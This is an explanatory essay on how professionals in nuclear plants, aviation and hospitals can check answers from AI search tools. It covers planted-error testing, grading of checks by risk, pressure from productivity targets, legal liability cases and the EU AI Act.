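For more than twenty years, airports have used threat image projection software, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds or misses it, the software shows a message that the threat was artificial. Supervisors can then measure how many threats each screener detects, which they couldn't do with real bombs because these are so rare.

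The false threats may also keep screeners alert by making threats less rare. In a 2007 study of simulated baggage searches, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that brief practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. Showing that false threats help screeners find more real weapons is harder, because screeners might just get better at recognising the software's stock of pictures.

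Stein also notes that aviation training reduces automation bias more when it includes deliberate failures of the automation than when it only warns about them. Planted errors would give engineers the same experience in their daily work. They should include missing bulletins and superseded procedures as well as wrong numbers, or engineers will learn to check only numbers. The software must reveal each planted error before the engineer signs, so that the error can't reach a mechanic.

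If an office plants 30 errors over several months and its engineers catch 24, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious problem in the office, but not to judge one engineer who saw three of the errors. If the tool gets 0.3% of answers wrong, the engineers would need to ask it about 10,000 questions to encounter 30 errors without planting any.

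### A grading for one engineering office

No plant can apply the strictest check to every answer. An office that plans valve repairs could choose the check based on how much harm a wrong answer might do and whether anyone would notice the mistake in time. The office would still check every answer in some way, because the tool has not been through tool qualification or anything similar.

| Check | Example of a question | What the engineer does |
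|---|---|---|
| Glance at the source | Which procedure covers repacking this valve? | Opens the procedure and confirms the valve number and revision |
| Glance at the source | When did we last repair this valve? (for a planning meeting) | Finds the date in the maintenance record |
| Full reading | What is the torque limit for a valve in the office heating system? | Reads the whole table and its notes, then checks the indexes of revisions and bulletins |
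| Full reading | Why did this valve leak last time? | Reads the full repair report and looks for later reports that disagree |
| Second person | What is the torque limit for an auxiliary feedwater valve? | Does a full reading, while a colleague finds the limit separately |
| Second person | Has any other plant reported this fault? (for a report to the NRC) | Reads the reports found, while a colleague searches separately in other ways |

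The answer to the first question needs only a quick check because the engineer will read the procedure anyway to plan the job. The two torque questions look almost identical, but wrong answers to them would have different consequences. A leak in the heating system would be obvious and fairly harmless, while a damaged auxiliary feedwater valve might go unnoticed until the reactor needed the water.

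The second person must start from the question and the plant's own document index, without seeing the AI answer or its citations and without using the same search tool. He writes down the limit he finds before comparing it with the first person's. If the two limits differ, both people go back to the documents, and neither should ask the tool to settle it. This grade doesn't replace the plant's existing rules on design verification and controlled documents.

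The scheme could still save a lot of time. Suppose the office asks the tool 1,000 questions a month. Of the answers, 600 need a one-minute glance and 350 need a ten-minute reading. The other 50 need a ten-minute reading and half an hour of a colleague's time. Checking takes about 102 hours, and using the tool takes another 17 if each question takes a minute. Manual searches of 30 minutes each would take 500 hours. If every answer needed both the reading and the colleague, checking alone would take 667 hours, and the office would be better off without the tool.

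Before the engineer sees an answer, the office should set its checking grade according to how she plans to use it. A red light or a failed automatic check can raise the grade, but a green light should never lower it, because several models can make the same mistake. If she later copies a date or number from her meeting notes into a work instruction, she must check it again at the work instruction's higher grade.

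## Who answers for an unchecked error when the employer sets the pace?

The office that plans valve repairs needs about 102 hours a month to check its AI search tool's answers properly. Suppose a manager sees that searches take 17 hours with the tool instead of 500 by hand, and assigns enough extra repair plans to fill the 483 hours he thinks the office has gained. The engineers must now either make time for the 102 hours of checking or sign for limits they haven't checked. The manager hasn't told anyone to skip a check, and only the engineers' names are on the forms.

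### When saved time becomes more work

The best evidence from the three fields comes from hospitals, though most of it concerns software that drafts notes from consultations. England's health service openly plans to use the time saved to treat more people. In *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), NHS England promises to save up to two or three minutes per consultation, "freeing up more time for them to see other patients". NHS England reports that emergency departments using the software saw 13.4% more patients per shift, and its three-year planning framework directs NHS organisations to adopt the software "at pace".

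According to Digital Health's *NHS productivity data to track trusts’ digital and tech adoption*, NHS England planned to publish each hospital trust's productivity growth monthly from February 2026 and expected technology to raise productivity by 2% a year. A trust whose doctors use the time saved to check their notes could look less productive than one whose doctors use it to see more patients.

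American studies have found smaller effects. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* compares more than 1,800 clinicians who used note-drafting software with 6,770 who didn't. The users saved a little time and saw slightly more patients, which brought in $167 a month per clinician, but they did about as much work on records outside working hours. The University of California, San Francisco found that doctors who adopted the software handled 2.8% more patient visits a week.

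Some American doctors feel pressure to work faster. Hughes (2026) reports in *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* that a fifth of physicians in a Doximity survey said AI had already raised expectations of their productivity, and another 42% worried that it would. At a conference in November, Haider Warraich, a cardiologist who manages health research for the US government, questioned the common promise that AI will give patients longer with their doctors. "What is the incentive for that?" he asked, according to Health Data Management's *Doctors disagree on whether AI’s time savings will reach patients* (2026). Carolyn Jasik of the health company Verily was more hopeful but agreed that the payment system was the problem.

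Employers don't have to fill the time AI saves with more work. In the AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*, a doctor at a medical group that had adopted the software says her colleagues could spend the hour as they liked, and that the group didn't see it as a way to add appointments.

There is less evidence from aviation and utilities. Aviation Week reports that Alice Belcher of Delta told the Orlando maintenance conference that AI wouldn't replace workers, but "somebody who knows how to use it" would. Her remark puts pressure on workers to use AI, though it sets no target. No airline or nuclear utility appears to have published a quota for its mechanics' or engineers' use of AI search tools.

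Software companies have been much more explicit. In April 2025 the chief executive of Shopify, an online retail platform, called effective AI use a basic expectation of every employee and said it would count in performance reviews. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who hadn't adopted its AI tools.

### A company that ordered its developers to double their output

The effect of such an order on checking is easiest to measure in software, where computers record every change and every review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at an unnamed mid-sized company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months. Productivity meant the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer got accepted per month.

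Output barely changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. By April 2026, active developers were proposing an average of 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2. He et al. attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI, and they can't tell how much of the rest was due to AI. The typical change also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

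Other developers were supposed to review all this code, but the number of reviewers grew by only half while the number of changes tripled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. With three times as many changes, the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of changes.

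The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, although we might expect more mistakes to get through. The AI reviewers may have caught the errors people no longer looked for, or the human reviews may never have caught many serious errors. The share of reversals is also a crude measure of quality, because developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss some defects and can't show whether the code has become harder to maintain.

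This result may not apply to a nuclear plant or a hospital. Developers can often test a change within minutes and undo it almost as quickly, but a mechanic can't restore an overstretched stud, and a wrong valve setting can stay hidden until an emergency. The software company could also let AI do much of the reviewing, while Appendix B requires people to verify a nuclear design.

The loss of human attention seems more likely to carry over. If engineers produce twice as many repair plans and the plant has the same number of verifiers, each verifier has half as much time for each plan. There are signs of this beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in code from 224 organisations, people usually reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than others. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes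 as they had on all changes in early 2024. The figure for changes made without AI was 46%, so reviewers now pay less attention to those too.

### What employers and professionals can each say

Employers have good reasons to want faster work. Slow searches cause harm as well as expense, because a patient may get worse while waiting and a valve keeps leaking while an engineer looks for its records. The nuclear industry is also short of experienced staff. A hospital or airline that ignores AI may lose business to a rival with lower costs. He and colleagues found that the gains from AI came mainly with sustained use, so an employer that leaves it to enthusiasts may never see them.

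Professionals complain that they are responsible for errors but don't control how much time they have to check. An engineer who answers for a torque limit needs enough time to look it up and the authority to delay the job if she can't find it. For *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (2026), Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues interviewed seven German hospital physicians who had used an AI system for choosing antibiotics. Some argued that doctors should stay in charge because they are legally accountable. Some also expected that savings from AI would put them under pressure to cut costs, and one thought health insurers would "advocate for listening to AI". Seven interviews are too few to show how common these views are.

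An employer could accept this complaint and still ask for more work, as long as it subtracts the checking time first. The valve office would then have about 381 hours a month for extra plans instead of 483.

### Who is answerable in law?

#### Nuclear plants

Under Appendix B, a company licensed to run a nuclear plant may delegate quality-assurance work but stays responsible for it. The company also answers for the accuracy of what it tells the NRC. Individuals answer directly to the NRC for deliberate misconduct under 10 CFR 50.5. An engineer who honestly misreads a table hasn't committed deliberate misconduct, but she may well have if the plant's procedure requires her to verify a limit and she signs that she did, knowing she didn't.

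The best-known case is Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The owner, FirstEnergy, had given the NRC misleading information about earlier inspections. The NRC fined it $5.45 million in 2005, and the next year its nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries convicted an engineer and a manager of misleading the NRC, and both received probation. The engineer's defenders said his superiors had refused him more time to clean the lid. The NRC does not appear to have taken enforcement action over an AI tool's answer.

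#### Airlines

Under 14 CFR 121.363, an airline is primarily responsible for keeping its aircraft airworthy, even if it pays another company to do the maintenance. A mechanic who signs for her work is also answerable for it, and the FAA can suspend or revoke her certificate. The pilot in command has final authority over the flight and direct responsibility for it.

A captain can sometimes defend himself by saying he relied on someone else. In *Administrator v. Fay and Takacs* (1992), the US National Transportation Safety Board limited this defence to tasks that belonged to another person, where the captain had no duty or ability to check the information himself and no reason to doubt it. A mechanic who relied on an AI search tool would have a weak claim to this defence, because she has her own duty to follow the current manual and can open it. No published case appears to have tested this.

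In the nearest decided case in aviation, Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount on his ticket after his trip. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$800 and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

#### Hospitals

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that a reasonably competent doctor would have acted differently and that the mistake caused harm. A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and may also be liable for choosing or maintaining its equipment badly. If the GP in the earlier example overdosed a patient with damaged kidneys, a court would probably ask whether a competent GP would have checked kidney function. Saying that the AI tool left out the warning would be a weak defence, since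 ordinary drug references include it.

Courts have had little opportunity to decide such cases. In 2024 Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford examined 51 US cases about injuries linked to health care software of all kinds. No published decision yet appears to address whether a clinician is liable for following a generative AI search tool. In a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, 2,000 Americans acting as mock jurors judged doctors more favourably for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Disagreeing with a tool may therefore sometimes be legally risky for a doctor.

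#### Vendors

A vendor's contract often shifts the risk to the user. For example, OpenAI's 2024 terms of use required customers to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. They also capped the company's liability at $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous year, whichever was more. Nuclear plants and hospitals can negotiate better terms, and a contract doesn't bind an injured patient who never agreed to it.

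Regulators can also act when vendors exaggerate their products' accuracy. Pieces Technologies sold Texas hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' records, and advertised a rate of severe hallucinations below 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, the company agreed to explain how it calculated such figures, but it paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing.

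A new EU directive treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient would still have to show that the tool was defective and caused the injury, which may be difficult if a doctor was supposed to check its answer.

### The record from the courts

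The fullest record of what happens when professionals don't check AI output comes from law. When a lawyer cites a case in court, the judge or the other side may look it up, and courts publish their decisions about what went wrong.

The leading English judgment is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a junior barrister cited five cases that didn't exist. The court concluded that she had either invented them deliberately or used AI, which she denied. In the other, a solicitor relied on research his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, have a professional duty to check it against authoritative sources. It referred both lawyers to their regulators.

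The judges also asked whether people other than those who had signed were at fault in how they trained and supervised the barrister and gave her the work. They told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures", and warned that the court could ask at future hearings whether they had done so. This is the closest any court here has come to addressing the employer's responsibility, though the judges focused more on training and supervision than on work targets.

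*United States v. Farris*, decided by the Sixth Circuit, a US appeals court, in April 2026, is closer to the engineer's situation because the lawyer used a specialist tool and all the sources were real. The court found that he had drafted a brief with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw, then spent six hours adding to it. The brief contained three quotations that weren't in the sources cited and misdescribed two earlier decisions. Although the lawyer had no disciplinary record in 40 years and admitted the failure promptly, the court removed him from the case, refused him payment and referred him for possible discipline. It said the risks remain "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

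These tools make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that use RAG hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may do better.

#### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a worldwide database of decisions about AI hallucinations in court documents. It held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

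Many of these decisions ended in a warning. Vaquill counted 116 professional sanctions among the 587 entries involving lawyers. When lawyers were ordered to pay, the median amount was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, including some orders to pay the other side's costs. The Fifth Circuit (2026) fined one lawyer $2,500 after finding that she had failed to verify an AI-drafted brief and wasn't forthcoming when asked about it. The court said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility.

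Publicity and fines haven't stopped the problem, but we can't tell whether lawyers have become more careless. Many more of them now use AI, judges know what to look for, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings had no errors or had errors that went unnoticed.

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a recent ruling in which a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over false AI citations and fined two of them $3,000. The third had received the document at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. His lack of time may have helped him avoid a fine, but the judge still found him in breach.

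The legal record probably understates how hard these errors are to catch in other fields. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check citations, but nobody is paid to prove an engineer's torque limit wrong. Most of these legal cases also involve invented sources or quotations, which are among the easiest errors to find.

### Does the human check protect the public or the tool?

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator can become a "moral crumple zone" when an automated system fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator can take the blame for automation they barely control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, in which public attention settled on the operators and pilots although badly designed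 systems had helped to confuse them.

A fatal crash in Arizona fits her description. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but also blamed Uber's poor supervision and its failure to deal with automation complacency. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

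The best reply to Elish is that the driver was looking at her phone. People who accept a safety job have a duty to do it, and fewer may bother if they can always blame the system. Investigators and courts can also hold a company responsible without excusing its employee. An engineer with an AI search tool usually has more control than a driver with a second to react, because she can open the current procedure. It is fair to blame her if her employer gives her ten minutes to do so and she doesn't, but she is much closer to a crumple zone if it gives her only one minute.

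In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. In his view, the requirement makes a poor tool seem safe to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor blame the overseer when the tool fails. Green would make the agency show, before anyone uses the tool, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

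Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can check by looking up the answer. His argument is therefore weaker for simple document searches, where an engineer can look up a torque limit, than for a diagnosis or a troubleshooting plan. A weak check may also be better than none if people will use the tool anyway. His remedy would suit all of these uses, since a plant can deliberately insert errors and measure how many its engineers catch in the time they actually have.

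### What lets a worker slow down?

Many hazardous workplaces give employees stop-work authority, the right to halt a job they believe is unsafe. Federal regulations establish this right at US Department of Energy sites, and commercial nuclear plants generally provide it through their own policies. It works best when the danger is visible and immediate, such as when a mechanic is about to open a pressurized pipe. An engineer with forty unchecked AI answers and a Friday deadline has no obvious moment to stop work.

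Appendix B requires people who perform quality-assurance work to have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". A verifier who can't finish her checks because of a target could cite this requirement. It is less clear how far it helps an engineer who is only preparing a repair plan.

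Under 10 CFR 50.7, a nuclear employer may not punish an employee for reporting a possible violation to the company or the NRC. The rule also protects someone who refuses to take part in an unlawful practice after telling the employer why it is unlawful. Workers can seek reinstatement and back pay through the Department of Labor, and the NRC can fine the employer. But an employer can still discipline a worker for a legitimate reason, and it might say the reason was that she missed her target. She is in a stronger position if she has already reported in writing that the target leaves no time for required checks.

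Aviation makes it easier to admit a mistake. Since 1976, pilots, mechanics and others have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that the FAA doesn't learn who sent them. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty, although it can still record a violation. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. A mechanic who followed a wrong AI answer could report the error and help others avoid it. If she knowingly signed for a check she hadn't done, the waiver probably wouldn't protect her.

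Reporting systems like this could show whether the same target is causing errors at several companies, but only if people mention the target in their reports. If someone writes only "mechanic used wrong torque value", the report leaves out both the AI tool and the deadline.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act sets duties for both the makers and the users of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override or stop it. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell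 workers before using such a system in the workplace.

These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring or managing workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

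Even then, many AI search tools will probably fall outside the high-risk rules. A tool that looks up documents for a nuclear engineer is unlikely to count as a safety component of the electricity supply. Aircraft come mainly under aviation law, which is why EASA is writing its own requirements. A clinical tool is more likely to be covered if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The Act also covers systems that evaluate workers' performance, so an AI system that scores engineers' productivity could be high-risk even though the search tool they must use to meet the target is not.

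The Act also doesn't mention the time oversight takes. A regulator could reasonably decide that "support" includes time, since an overseer with forty answers to check in an hour can't use her training or authority. Until a regulator does, an employer could appoint a well-trained overseer, let her reject any of the tool's answers, and still set a target that leaves her too little time to read them.
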